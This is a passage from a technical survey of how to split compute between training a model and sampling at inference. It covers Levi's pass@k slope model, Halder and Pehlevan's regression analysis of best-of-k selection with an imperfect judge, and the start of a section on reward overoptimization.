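According to Levi's abstract, the allocation rule "favors training before saturation and inference attempts after". In the introduction, Levi similarly advises investing in training until β_eff is near β and then prioritizing samples. The rule would be convenient for a developer, who could watch the slope during training and stop when it levels off.

But in the table, the quasi-static balance, which applies after saturation, favors training. At a slope of 3, about 93% of the next unit of compute should go to training when the budget is 100, and more than 99% when it is 10,000. In general, the balance makes k grow in proportion to $n^{2/(\beta+1)}$. The training law requires β > 2, so the exponent is below two thirds, and the share of the budget spent on samples shrinks toward zero as the budget grows. When the slope levels off, training loses one of its two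 benefits, but it still reduces the training error.

That second benefit depends on R, and the verbal rule makes sense if R is close to zero. Suppose the slope is $3 - 2/(1 + n/10)$, which climbs from 1 toward 3, and the other constants are one. When R = 1, training should get 86% of a budget of 100 and 98.7% of a budget of 10,000. As R approaches zero, it should get 36% and 7% of those budgets. So R determines whether training's share rises or falls with the budget.

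The training error is a squared distance and the failure rate is a probability, so R has to convert one into the other, and nothing in the model determines what R should be. The training error already affects the failure rate through the slope, so a developer whose users see only answers approved by a perfect checker has little reason to count it again. This favors a small R and the verbal rule. A developer who also serves single unchecked answers would want a larger R.

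Even at R = 0, the rule is approximate because the allocation condition treats $\tilde{P}$ as nearly constant. Levi finds that $\tilde{P}$ keeps improving with n after the slope has leveled off, so further training still has some value that the condition leaves out.

### Two experiments by Levi

Levi looked for the rising slope in two settings with real data. The first used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each labelled by many people. A pretrained image network, ResNet-18, turned each photograph into 512 features, and Levi trained only a linear head on them. Disagreement among the human labellers stood in for difficulty. The training error fell roughly as 1/n when n was large, and the slope of the failure curve rose with n and then leveled off.

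The features and the amounts of disagreement are real, but much of the rest comes from the model being tested. To get a single number to predict, Levi numbered the classes from 0 to 9 and took the mean and variance of the labels. In the dataset's standard numbering, a photograph that half the labellers call a cat (3) and half a dog (5) gets a mean of 4, the number for deer, and a variance of 1. An even split between airplane (0) and truck (9) gets a variance of about 20. A photograph's measured difficulty therefore depends on the arbitrary order of the classes. Levi also drew the training answers and the k test answers at random from a bell curve with that mean and variance, as the theory assumes. The experiment shows that the result holds for a distribution of difficulty that isn't a Gamma, but it is little evidence about other kinds of task.

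The second experiment is closer to practice. Flan-T5-XL, a language model from Google, wrote one solution for each training question in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Levi then fine-tuned a much smaller model, Flan-T5-small, on between 10 and 6,309 of these solutions, and measured pass@k on the test questions with an exact numerical checker. The small model's own answers varied, as in ordinary use. The slope again rose with n and leveled off. The error of the small model's single best guess fell only modestly and was unstable, because a few answers were off by very large amounts.

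This result comes from one pair of models, both weak by current standards. Each run made one pass through its data in batches of four, so runs with more data also trained for longer, from about three update steps to almost 1,600. The plateau could come from the small model's limits rather than the difficulty of the questions. Levi used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and notes that the saturation point depends on LoRA's capacity and the choice of models. Both experiments support the rising slope, but neither divided a budget between training and inference, so neither tested the allocation rule outside the solvable model.

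### Pretrained language models

Levi conjectures that the slope also rises and levels off as language models get more pretraining. Independent measurements support the rise. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports pass@k on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, for models trained with different amounts of compute. At each training budget, −log pass@k fell roughly as a power of k, and the power was steeper for models with more training. The paper's scaling law includes this effect through a term that multiplies the logarithm of training compute by the logarithm of k.

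*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), which Levi co-wrote, finds the same interaction from the training side. On GSM8K, the exponent for pretraining compute rises from about 0.12 to 0.375 as k grows. A tenfold increase in training compute removes about 24% of the reducible part of −log pass@k at the lower exponent and 58% at the higher one.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an older comparison, found no such effect. When plotted against the logarithm of k, the pass@k curves of models from the same family differed only by a horizontal shift. A weaker model then needs a constant multiple of the stronger model's samples to reach the same pass@k, which is what a fixed exponent would produce. Krajewski and colleagues provide a better test of what training does, because they trained their own models under one recipe at many budgets, whereas *Large Language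 Monkeys* compared finished models.

The two versions of the Train-to-Test laws differ on whether training changes the exponent on k. In the first, by Roberts and colleagues, the exponent doesn't depend on training. In the second, the failure rate at large k falls with an exponent of μν, which changes as the loss falls. The first version has a smaller error on overtrained models, but this doesn't settle which is right about the exponent, because the first predicts a loss and the second predicts an accuracy.

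The plateau has less support. In the law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted, the slope changes by the same amount with every tenfold rise in training compute and never levels off. Levi also allows that a stronger model may simplify a task and so move the plateau. A developer who wanted to stop training at saturation would have trouble predicting where that is.

The slope looks easier to forecast. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to runs below 6 × 10²¹ operations and to k of at most 32, and its predictions for the held-out data had an average relative error of 7.9%. With a perfect checker, a developer could therefore use smaller runs to estimate how training changes the value of samples, and include that estimate in the plan before the main run starts.

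## A solvable model with an imperfect reward: how many samples help

Extra samples never lower the success rate when the checker is perfect, but they can make results worse in the regression problem that Halder and Pehlevan study. As in Levi's problem, a linear model trains on n examples, but here a judge that can favor the wrong answer chooses among the k samples. Their paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives formulas for the error and for the best number of samples.

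### The set-up

Each input is a list of d features, x. The right answer is a weighted sum of the features,

$$\mu_T(x) = \frac{w_T \cdot x}{\sqrt{d}},$$

and the list of weights $w_T$ has the name "teacher". A training example pairs an input with its right answer plus random noise of variance σ².

The model learns by Bayesian linear regression. It starts from a prior, which is a bell curve of variance γ² around zero for each weight, and updates it on the n examples. Training therefore ends with a range of plausible weights rather than one best guess, and each answer is a random draw from a bell curve with mean m(x) and variance s²(x). If the features are independent and each has variance S²,

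$$m(x) = \frac{S^2}{S^2+R}\,\mu_T(x), \qquad s^2(x) = \sigma^2 + \gamma^2\,\frac{R}{S^2+R}\cdot\frac{\|x\|^2}{d}.$$

When n is much larger than d, R is about σ²d/(γ²n). The prior pulls the weights toward zero, so the average answer is too close to zero, and more training reduces this bias by reducing R. The spread s falls only to σ, because the model's answers reproduce the noise in its training data. Both formulas assume the noise is small enough that the random errors it causes in m(x) don't matter.

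The judge scores an answer by its distance from a target:

$$r(y,x) = -\big(y - \mu_R(x)\big)^2, \qquad \mu_R(x) = \frac{w_R\cdot x}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The judge rewards answers for being close to its target, which is the right answer only when the judge is exact, meaning it has the teacher's weights. The system draws k answers and picks one by softmax over their rewards, with selection temperature T. The error is the squared distance between the returned answer and the right one, averaged over the random draws.

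Three quantities determine the error for a given input, k and T:

- s, the spread of the model's answers;
- $\Delta_T = m - \mu_T$, the model's mean error, or bias;
- $\Delta_R = m - \mu_R$, the distance between the model's average answer and the judge's target.

A single sample has an error of $\Delta_T^2 + s^2$ regardless of the judge. The quantity $\Delta_R$ is the judge's distance from the model, which equals the judge's distance from the truth only if the model has no bias.

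### A model that is right on average

In the simplest case, $\Delta_T = 0$ and the model's answers scatter around the right one. The numbers for this case come from a worked example based on the set-up above, and most of them aren't in the paper.

Suppose the right answer is 10 and s = 2, so a single sample has an error of s² = 4. A judge whose target is 11 is off by 0.5s, and one whose target is 13 is off by 1.5s. At T = 0, the system returns the sample closest to the target. With two samples, the average error is

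$$s^2\left(1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\,e^{-\Delta_R^2/s^2}\right).$$

With unlimited samples, one of them lands exactly on the target, so the error is $\Delta_R^2$. The table gives errors in units of s².

| Judge is off by | 1 sample | Best-of-2 | Best-of-5 | Unlimited samples, T = 0 | Unlimited samples, best T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5s | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
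| 1s | 1 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.5s | 1 | 0.93 | 1.43 | 2.25 | 0.89 |

If the judge is off by 0.5s, drawing more samples keeps lowering the error. If it is off by 1s, two samples are best, since a third raises the error from 0.77 to 0.79. Two are also best if it is off by 1.5s, but they improve only slightly on a random draw. A third sample then raises the error to 1.12, and with unlimited samples the error is more than twice that of a random draw.

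Two samples are never worse than one here, however bad the judge is. A judge whose target is far too high picks the larger of the two, and the larger of two draws from a bell curve has an average squared distance from the center no larger than that of a single draw. For the largest of three draws, the average squared distance is larger, at about 1.28s².

The best k becomes finite once the judge is off by more than about 0.71s. To see why, let u be the distance between the returned answer and the judge's target. Given u, the average error is

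$$\Delta_R^2 + u^2 - 2\,\Delta_R\,u\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_R\,u}{s^2}\right).$$

The last term arises because the model's answers are denser on the side of the target that faces the right answer, so an answer that misses the target tends to miss toward the right answer. More samples bring u closer to zero, where the expression is approximately $\Delta_R^2 + u^2(1 - 2\Delta_R^2/s^2)$. If $\Delta_R$ is less than s/√2, or about 0.71s, the error keeps falling as u shrinks, so every additional sample helps. If $\Delta_R$ is greater, the error falls below $\Delta_R^2$ and then rises back to it, so some finite k does better than unlimited sampling. Halder and Pehlevan derive a formula for large k in which the correction to $\Delta_R^2$ changes sign at the same threshold.

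Just above the threshold, oversampling does little damage. For a judge that is off by 0.75s, choosing the best k instead of sampling without limit reduces the error by at most 0.02s². The damage grows with the square of the judge's error, so a developer who is unsure about a judge risks much more by oversampling if the judge is very bad than if it is borderline.

This case also shows a limit of the model, because the answers scatter around the right one and a system could average them to get an error of s²/k without any judge. At k = 5 the error is 0.20s², which is lower than best-of-5 gives with a judge that is off by 0.5s but higher than it gives with an exact judge. A system can't average written proofs, but when answers are short, a majority vote works in a similar way. Halder and Pehlevan sketch an extension in which an answer earns extra credit if other samples agree with it, but they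 don't analyze this extension in detail.

### A biased model

When the model is biased, the direction of the judge's error matters as well as its size. Suppose the right answer is 10, but the model's answers scatter around 6, again with s = 2. A single sample has an error of 16 + 4 = 20. A judge whose target is 8 and one whose target is 12 are both off by 2, and with unlimited samples at T = 0 both give an error of 4.

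With the target at 8, more samples always help. They pull the returned answer from around 6 toward 8, and every step of the way is in the right direction. With the target at 12, the returned answer passes 10 on its way up. The error bottoms out at about 1 with roughly 30 samples and then rises to 4. In general, the large-k formula gives a finite best k at T = 0 if

$$(\mu_R - \mu_T)(\mu_R - m) > \frac{s^2}{2}.$$

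For the two judges, the left side is −4 and 12, and the right side is 2.

A developer could therefore measure how far a judge is from the truth on a set of reference answers and still not know whether the best k is finite. The condition also depends on m and s, which are properties of the trained model. In this example, the judge that makes oversampling harmful is the more useful of the two if the developer stops sampling in time, because the error never falls below 4 with the judge whose target is at 8.

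### Choosing less strictly

Raising the selection temperature is one way to guard against a bad judge. With unlimited samples, softmax selection is equivalent to drawing one answer from the model's bell curve after reweighting it by $e^{r/T}$. The result is another bell curve, with an error of

$$\left(\Delta_T - \frac{\Delta_R}{1+t}\right)^2 + s^2\,\frac{t}{1+t}, \qquad t = \frac{T}{2s^2}.$$

At t = 0 the returned answer is the judge's target, and at very large t it is an ordinary draw from the model. At intermediate t, selection moves the average answer part of the way to the target and narrows the spread of answers.

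Without bias, the best temperature is zero for a judge that is off by less than 0.71s. Beyond that point it is $T = 4\Delta_R^2 - 2s^2$, and the error is

$$s^2\left(1 - \frac{s^2}{4\Delta_R^2}\right).$$

This is always below s², so with the right temperature even a very bad judge reduces the error, but only slightly. A judge that is off by 1.5s reduces it by 11%, and one that is off by 3s reduces it by less than 3%.

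The developer has to know $\Delta_R$ and s to find this temperature. Suppose a developer believes the judge is off by 1s and sets T = 2s², which would be correct for such a judge. If the judge is really off by 1.5s, the error with unlimited samples is 1.06s², slightly larger than the error without selection.

A higher temperature also makes it safer to draw many samples. Once k is large, another sample raises the error if halving T would raise the error of unlimited sampling. This is because the leading correction for a finite k depends on the squares of the weights $e^{r/T}$, which are the weights at half the temperature. For the unbiased model, extra samples eventually raise the error if the judge is off by more than 0.71s at T = 0, 0.93s at T = 2s², or 1.5s at T = 10s². Halder and Pehlevan find the same pattern in simulations. With some judges, more samples always help at a high temperature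 but help only up to a finite k at a lower one.

### Formulas for the best k and the best temperature

At high temperatures the reward only slightly tilts the choice, and Halder and Pehlevan can expand the error in powers of 1/T for any k. The expansion works for any model, reward and loss, not just for regression:

$$\text{error} \approx \bar\ell + \left(1-\frac1k\right)\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,r)}{T} + \left(1-\frac1k\right)\left(1-\frac2k\right)\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell,(r-\bar r)^2\big)}{2T^2}.$$

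Here ℓ is the loss on one answer, bars denote averages over the model's answers, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

The middle term depends on whether better answers get higher rewards. When answers are either right or wrong, with a loss of 0 or 1, the covariance is −p(1−p) times the gap between the average reward of right answers and that of wrong ones, where p is the chance of a right answer. If the model gets a question right half the time and the judge scores right answers one point higher on average, selection at T = 10 raises accuracy by at most about 2.5 percentage points. This term always improves as k grows, so by itself it can't produce a finite best k.

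The last term is positive when bad answers tend to have unusually high or low rewards. If some bad answers get very high rewards, strict selection will pick them. But the term is also positive for an exact judge, which gives bad answers very low rewards, and then it only means that the benefit of stricter selection levels off. A developer therefore can't tell from the term's sign alone whether extra samples will do harm.

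For the regression problem, the expansion becomes

$$\text{error} \approx \Delta_T^2 + s^2 - \left(1-\frac1k\right)\frac{C_1}{t} + \left(1-\frac1k\right)\left(1-\frac2k\right)\frac{C_2}{t^2},$$

with

$$C_1 = s^2 + 2\Delta_T\Delta_R, \qquad C_2 = C_1 + \Delta_R^2.$$

The paper has a further term in 1/t³, but its formulas for the best k and the best temperature don't use it. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

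$$k = \frac{4}{3}\cdot\frac{t_*}{t_* - t}, \qquad t_* = \frac{3C_2}{C_1},$$

rounded to a whole number. This applies when $C_1$ and $C_2$ are positive and t is below $t_*$. Above $t_*$, more samples always help. The paper also gives an approximation, $2t_*/(t_*-t)$, but that is half as large again and doesn't match the derivative.

The formula only holds when t is well above 1, so it does not cover good judges. If the judge's target is close to the model's average answer, $C_2/C_1$ is about 1 and $t_*$ is about 3. For an unbiased model with an exact judge at t = 2, the formula would give a best k of 4, even though more samples still reduce the error.

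Where the formula holds, k doesn't matter much. For an unbiased model with a judge that is off by 5s and T = 104s² (so t = 52 and $t_*$ = 78), the best k is 4. Four samples reduce the error by 1.1% compared with a single sample, and unlimited samples reduce it by 1.0%. At such a high temperature, selection is close to random, so the developer can't gain or lose much by changing k. The large losses in the table above occur at T = 0, where the expansion doesn't apply.

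For a fixed k above 2, the same expansion gives the best temperature:

$$t = 2\left(1 - \frac{2}{k}\right)\frac{C_2}{C_1}.$$

The best temperature rises with the judge's distance from the model. It also rises with k, because a larger set of samples gives a bad judge more extreme answers to choose from. The formula works fairly well even outside its intended range. For an unbiased model, unlimited samples and a judge that is off by 1.5s, it gives T = 13s², while the exact value is 7s². But the error curve is flat near its minimum, so using the formula's value raises the error only from 0.89s² to 0.91s².

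### Why the best judge can differ from the teacher

An exact judge sounds like the best one possible, but at any temperature above zero selection moves the average answer only part of the way to the target. If the model has a bias, a judge whose target lies beyond the truth can make up the difference. Halder and Pehlevan find that the best target is

$$\mu_R = \mu_T - \frac{k}{k-2}\,t\,\Delta_T,$$

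as long as the shift is small compared with the teacher's weights. In simulations with k = 50, a judge with slightly shifted weights had a lower error than one with the teacher's, and the best shift grew in proportion to T.

In the earlier model, answers scatter around 6 when the right answer is 10. At T = 2s² and with unlimited samples, selection moves the average answer halfway to the judge's target. An exact judge, whose target is 10, moves the average to 8, for an error of 6. A judge whose target is 14 moves it to 10, leaving an error of 2, which comes entirely from the remaining spread.

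This judge is better only because its error cancels the model's. With a model that had no bias, the same judge would move the average answer from 10 to 12 and raise the error from 2 to 6. So a developer can't measure a judge's quality once and use that number for every model. Halder and Pehlevan suggest an analogous method for language models, which they leave to future work. A separate classifier would learn a model's systematic weaknesses and decide which queries the judge should score.

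### How fast an exact judge helps

With an exact judge at T = 0, the error for large k is

$$\frac{\pi s^2}{k^2}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta_T^2}{s^2}\right).$$

The chance that a sample lands within a small distance of the right answer is proportional to that distance, so the closest of k samples is typically at a distance proportional to 1/k. The error is the square of this distance, so it scales as 1/k².

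The exponential factor captures the effect of bias. An unbiased model needs about 18 samples to bring the error down to 0.01s². A model with a bias of 2s needs about 130 because it rarely produces answers near the right one. Training therefore affects the constant through s and $\Delta_T$, but not the exponent. In Levi's model, by contrast, training makes the failure curve steeper. The two results are compatible because Levi measures the chance of missing a fixed tolerance over inputs of widely varying difficulty, while the 1/k² law describes the average distance on a single input. Halder and Pehlevan use their law to identify when more samples reduce the error faster than more training data.

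The exponent of 2 depends on the bell curve, which places a reasonable share of the model's answers near the correct one. If the density of answers instead falls to zero near the judge's target, in proportion to the qth power of the distance, the error of an exact judge falls as $k^{-2/(q+1)}$. At q = 3, halving the error takes four times as many samples, compared with 1.4 times as many for a bell curve.

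### Experiments with language models

Halder and Pehlevan looked for a finite best k and a best temperature in language models that solve GSM8K problems. In the main experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated k solutions to each problem, with eight worked examples in the prompt and a low sampling temperature of 0.2. Another small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, scored each solution from 0 to 10. The system then chose one solution by softmax over the scores, and Halder and Pehlevan measured the probability that the chosen solution had the correct final answer.

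The judge had either a weak prompt, little more than "Score 0-10", or a strong one that asked it to consider the logic of the reasoning and the accuracy of the final answer. In one example from the paper, a solution has nine eggs left to sell at two dollars each, states that 9 × 2 = 20, and then gives the correct answer, 18. The judge scored it 0 with the weak prompt and 5 with the strong one.

The error was lowest at a finite k when the selection temperature was fixed, and at a temperature above zero when k was fixed. The strong prompt lowered the best temperature but barely changed the best k. Likewise, in the regression problem, the best temperature falls as the judge improves, while the best k stays about the same over a range of judges.

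There was no longer a finite best k with a much better judge, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model that scores each step of a solution and not just the whole. With this judge and a low selection temperature, the error fell almost steadily as k grew. Selection raised Llama's accuracy from 77% to 87%, whereas the Mistral judge raised it by only 1 percentage point. Tests with five other solution-writing models, including Qwen3-8B and gemma-3-4b-it, gave further examples of a best temperature.

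In their conference slides, Halder and Pehlevan say that the results match the theory "qualitatively", and the experiments can't support a stronger claim. The formulas for the best k and the best temperature need values for s, $\Delta_T$ and $\Delta_R$, and a written solution has no obvious equivalent of these distances. The experiments therefore check that a best k and a best temperature exist, but not whether the theory can predict their values.

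Even the finite best k with the Mistral judge is weak evidence, because the total gain from selection was small. One percentage point is about 13 questions on GSM8K's test set of 1,319, so the exact position of the minimum could be largely due to chance. The comparison of the two prompts also used only one set of solutions from Llama. The contrast between the judges is more convincing, because a 10-point gain is much larger than chance would explain.

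The experiments also test the power law. With the process reward model at T = 0, the error fell roughly as a power of k, but the exponents in the Halder and Pehlevan slides are far below 2, at 0.187 for Llama-3-8B and 0.063 for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Halving the error therefore takes about 41 times as many samples for Llama and about 60,000 times as many for DeepSeek.

Halder and Pehlevan account for the low exponents by setting q to about 10 and 31, which would mean that these models produce almost no answers close to the judge's target. But they chose these values to fit the curves and didn't measure the density of answers. Differences in difficulty between questions could also produce a slow power law, as they do for pass@k, and so could mistakes by the process reward model. A developer extrapolating the fitted curve to a much larger k would need to know which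 explanation is right, because the error would level off at a floor if the reward model's mistakes were the cause, but keep falling under the other two explanations.

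## What the imperfect-reward model says about the split

Halder and Pehlevan prove one result about whether extra compute should go to training or to sampling, and it applies only when the judge is exact. Their model also has implications for an imperfect judge, but the calculations of these later in this section aren't in their paper.

### Training against sampling with an exact judge

Remark 6 in the paper compares the elasticity of the error in k with its elasticity in n, the number of training examples. Under the following conditions, the elasticity in k is 2, so a 1% rise in k lowers the error by about 2%, far more than a 1% rise in n does.

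- The judge has the teacher's weights, the selection temperature is zero and k is large. The error then falls as 1/k², which is where the 2 comes from.
- There are many more training examples than features. The spread of the model's answers is then almost down to σ, the noise in the training data, and more examples can hardly narrow it.
- The prior is broad, which the paper expresses as R ≪ σ². Since R is about σ²d/(γ²n), the noise cancels and the condition becomes γ² ≫ d/n. A narrow prior would hold the weights near zero and leave a bias for further training to remove.

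The last two conditions describe a model that has little left to learn, so it isn't surprising that sampling does better. The formula for the elasticity in n shows how much better. Let ρ be the model's average squared bias divided by σ². If all features have the same variance,

$$\text{elasticity in } n = \frac{2\rho}{1-2\rho}.$$

This reaches 2 when ρ is one third, so sampling has the larger elasticity as long as the squared bias is below a third of the noise variance. For features with unequal variances, Appendix E of the paper gives an upper bound instead. If R is a tenth of σ², the elasticity in n is at most about 0.04.

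The condition R ≪ σ² is much stricter than necessary. With the noise, prior and ten features that Halder and Pehlevan use in the accompanying plot, R falls below σ² only with more than 10 million examples. They note that R² < σ² is enough, which takes about 1,000 examples, but that condition omits constants. With the teacher weights from the plot, the formula gives a crossover at about 3,500 examples. At 10,000 examples, ρ is 0.04 and the elasticity in n is about 0.09.

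Sampling loses its advantage as the task gets noisier. With noisier training data, the model relies more on its prior, so its squared bias grows as σ⁴ while the variance of its answers grows only as σ². At 10,000 examples, doubling σ raises the elasticity in n from 0.09 to 0.47, and tripling σ raises it to 2.6, above the elasticity of sampling.

Even with an exact judge, more data can also reduce the error more than more samples do when the selection temperature is high, as Halder and Pehlevan show in a second plot. At such temperatures selection is close to random, so extra samples add little. The table compares the two cases at 10,000 examples, using their formulas and the settings above.

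| Selection temperature | Effect of doubling n | Effect of doubling k |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, k large | error falls by 3% | error falls by 75% |
| 20σ², k = 10 | error falls by 2.7% | error falls by 0.4% |

Training compute produces about the same gain in both rows. It beats inference compute in the second row only because selecting with an imprecise reward model loses most of the gain that an exact one could provide.

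The elasticities compare equal percentage increases, and 1% of a large training run may use more compute than 1% of the sampling. So even with an exact judge, a larger elasticity in k doesn't mean that the next unit of compute should go to sampling. The best split gives each side compute in proportion to its elasticity. Inference should therefore get about 23 times as much compute as training at 10,000 examples and about 98 times as much at 20,000, so training's share falls from 4% to 1%. A developer could calculate these splits before training, given the noise, the prior and the size of the teacher's weights.

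### A judge that is slightly wrong

Remark 6 gives no optimal split for an imperfect judge. Halder and Pehlevan conclude more loosely that adding inference compute helps more than adding training compute when the task is easy enough and the judge is a "good quality reward model", but their proof requires an exact reward model. They leave a careful analysis of the trade-off in language models open.

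Their large-k formula does show what a small error in the judge would change. Let ε be the distance between the judge's target and the right answer, and suppose the model is right on average, with spread s. At zero selection temperature,

$$\text{error} \approx \varepsilon^2 + \frac{\pi s^2}{k^2}\,e^{\varepsilon^2/s^2}\left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon^2}{s^2}\right).$$

The elasticity of 2 applies only to the second term. If the judge is off by a tenth of the model's spread, the two terms are about equal at 18 samples, where the elasticity in k has fallen to 1. By 100 samples, the elasticity is 0.06. So even with a good judge, the conclusion of Remark 6 holds only over a limited range of k.

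For a judge this good, the ε² term acts like the floor in the additive scaling law and doesn't change the best split. But the last bracket depends on s, which training reduces. Once s falls below about 1.4ε, the bracket turns negative and extra samples eventually raise the error. A planner choosing the split can then no longer treat the judge's mistakes as a constant and ignore them.

### The judge as a third use of the budget

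With unlimited samples, best-of-k returns the answer the judge scores highest, so the error is ε² whichever model generated the samples. Neither more samples nor more training of that model can then lower the error, but improving the judge can, and halving ε cuts the error to a quarter.

A budget split only between training and inference therefore leaves out the judge. If a developer can also spend compute on the judge, the best split still gives each of the three uses compute in proportion to its elasticity. When k is very large, the elasticities for training and sampling are near zero, so the next unit of compute should go to the judge.

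A better judge also makes additional samples more useful. Suppose the model's spread is 0.6 and the judge is off by 0.6. The error is lowest at k = 2, where it is 0.28. If the developer improves the judge so that it is off by only 0.3, the error at k = 2 drops to 0.18, and further samples reduce it toward 0.09. A developer who fixed k at 2 before improving the judge would be left with about twice the error that further sampling could reach.

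Some of the judge's compute is used once, such as for training it on more labelled answers. The rest is used again for every answer it scores, such as when it reasons for longer or votes several times. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of how well answers follow instructions, gives an idea of how much this recurring compute helps. It measures how closely a judge's ranking of answers matches the benchmark's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. When ranking answers by overall assessment, the open model Qwen-3-32B scored 0.129 with one verdict, 0.165 with a majority of five and 0.158 with a majority of nine. Another open model, GLM-4.6, scored 0.270 with one verdict, 0.304 with seven votes and 0.293 with nine. Turning off long reasoning lowered the scores to 0.106 for Qwen-3-32B and 0.253 for GLM-4.6.

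The gains from voting flatten after five to seven votes, as one would expect if repeated verdicts cancel a judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. The judge in the regression model has only a consistent error, so voting would not help. Better ways of combining votes might increase the gains somewhat. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* notes that a majority vote treats a narrow split like a strong consensus, and proposes a calibration method that uses the full distribution of votes.

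Voting also uses a lot of compute, because each of the k answers needs several verdicts. Five verdicts on each of 20 answers make 100 judge calls per query. If a judge call uses as much compute as writing an answer, each query uses as much compute as writing 120 answers, compared with 40 when each answer gets one verdict. The compute for training a judge doesn't grow with the number of queries, so a heavily used product has more reason to put compute into training.

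*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a preprint, states a theorem about dividing a budget between training a process reward model and drawing samples for best-of-k. The best division depends on the reward model's error. In the paper's worked case, labelling each step of the training solutions, rather than only the final answers, roughly halves the share of the budget that should go to training the reward model. The halving is only a rough guide, because the theorem gives growth rates without exact constants. Under the theorem, the amount that should go to training also stays nearly fixed as the budget grows, and almost all of any increase should go to samples. That would be a poor division in the regression model, where the reward model's error is the only error left once k is large.

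Paying for a better judge does not permanently lower the error either. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that all the judge models in its experiments did somewhat worse on questions they had not seen in training. A judge may also make more mistakes on a stronger model's answers. The regression model excludes this possibility by keeping the judge's target fixed.

### A fixed judge and an improving model

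The best k can change with training even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the judge's target is always 0.6 away from the right answer, and the model's answers scatter around the right answer with a spread of 1 early in training and 0.6 after more training. The table gives the average squared error at zero selection temperature.

| Model's spread | 1 sample | Best-of-2 | Best-of-3 | Best-of-4 | Unlimited samples |
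|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.276 | 0.285 | 0.299 | 0.36 |

For the first model, every additional sample helps, and unlimited sampling removes 64% of the error. For the second, the best k is 2, and unlimited sampling is no better than a single answer. The difference comes from the models' own accuracy, not from a worse judge. The first model's typical answer is further from the truth than the judge's target is, so moving toward the target reduces the error. The second model's typical answer is already as close to the truth as the target is, so strict selection replaces the model's random errors with the judge's constant one. If the spread fell further, to 0.4, a single sample would have an error of 0.16, and unlimited sampling would more than double it.

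Suppose a developer tests the first model, finds that drawing more samples keeps reducing the error, and fixes k at 100 for the final system. After the longer training run, the system's error is still 0.36. The extra training seems not to have helped, although the new model could reach an error of 0.276 with a fiftieth of the sampling compute.

The example also shows why a constant exchange rate between training and inference can fail. With an exact judge, the first model would need only three samples to get the error down to 0.3. With this judge, the error never falls below 0.36 however many samples the model draws, so the developer has to train the model further, improve the judge or select less strictly.

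The example's most important simplification is that it gives the model no mean error. In the regression problem, noise in the training data sets a minimum spread, and a model whose spread is far above that minimum also has a poorly estimated average. If the minimum is 0.6 and the prior is broad, a spread of 1 corresponds to about 1.6 training examples per feature, and the average answer is typically off by 0.8. Halder and Pehlevan drop this error by assuming small noise. Including it would raise the first model's single-sample error from 1 to 1.64 but leave the error with unlimited samples at 0.36. The reversal would remain, and training would look more valuable.

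The bell curve is another simplification because it gives every answer some chance of appearing, so enough sampling eventually produces the one the judge scores highest. A language model may never write that answer, and training can change which answers it does write. The limit also differs when answers are simply right or wrong. The error with unlimited samples is then the share of questions on which the highest-scoring answer the model can write is wrong. Training can change that share even if the judge's score for each answer stays fixed.

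### What a plan would need beforehand

In the regression problem, a developer can calculate the spread and the bias for any n before training if they know the noise, the prior, the number and variance of the features, and the weights of the teacher and the judge. They can then work out the best k for each n and the best split. So an imperfect judge doesn't, in principle, rule out planning the split in advance.

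Training can't push the spread below the noise floor σ, so if the model has no mean error and the judge is off by less than about 0.71σ, more samples help at every stage of training. For a judge that is off by 0.6, this holds if σ is at least 0.85. If σ is smaller, the best k becomes finite past some point in training.

For a language model, the developer knows the budget before training, can forecast the number of queries, and can test an existing judge on reference answers. But they can't yet observe how much the new model's answers vary, which mistakes it tends to make, or whether the judge favors those mistakes. Halder and Pehlevan's general formula uses the covariance between reward and loss, which is an average over the trained model's answers. Their paper also uses a second average over those answers, which measures how unevenly the reward weights are spread across the samples, and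 therefore how many samples are needed to approach the result of unlimited sampling.

The methods in two other papers depend on the trained model in the same way. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that the effect of more samples depends on the highest scores the reward model gives to correct and to incorrect answers. If the scores of incorrect answers vary widely enough, some exceed those of the correct answers, and oversampling does harm. The paper derives a test for this risk that needs only reward scores, not correctness labels. *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (2026) predicts the gain from best-of-k using labelled answers, before any reward model has scored them. Both methods could make a pilot less expensive, but they need answers from the finished model, so neither can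 determine in advance how long to train it.

A developer could instead try to forecast the missing quantities from smaller training runs. The fixed-judge example suggests that they should not extrapolate the best k. With a judge that is off by 0.6, more samples help every model whose spread is above about 0.85. If all the smaller runs were in that range, unlimited sampling would look best in each of them, and the developer could not tell from the trend that the final model should use two samples. A developer who tracked the spread and the judge's error separately could see the spread approaching the point where extra samples start to do harm.

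## Theorems on selecting with an imperfect reward

The regression model assumes bell curves and a reward model whose only error is a misplaced target. The theorems below apply to any language model and almost any reward model, but most of them only bound how badly selection can go, without giving the exact error. These bounds require just one or two summary numbers about the language model and the reward model.

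### Reward overoptimization

Reward overoptimization is the loss of true quality from selecting or training too hard on an imperfect reward. It happens with best-of-k because a larger set of samples is more likely to include an unusual answer that the reward model scores far too high.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted an early law for this effect. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its labels, selected answers with those, and scored the results with the gold-standard model. They measured how hard best-of-k selects by

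$$d = \sqrt{\log k - \frac{k-1}{k}},$$

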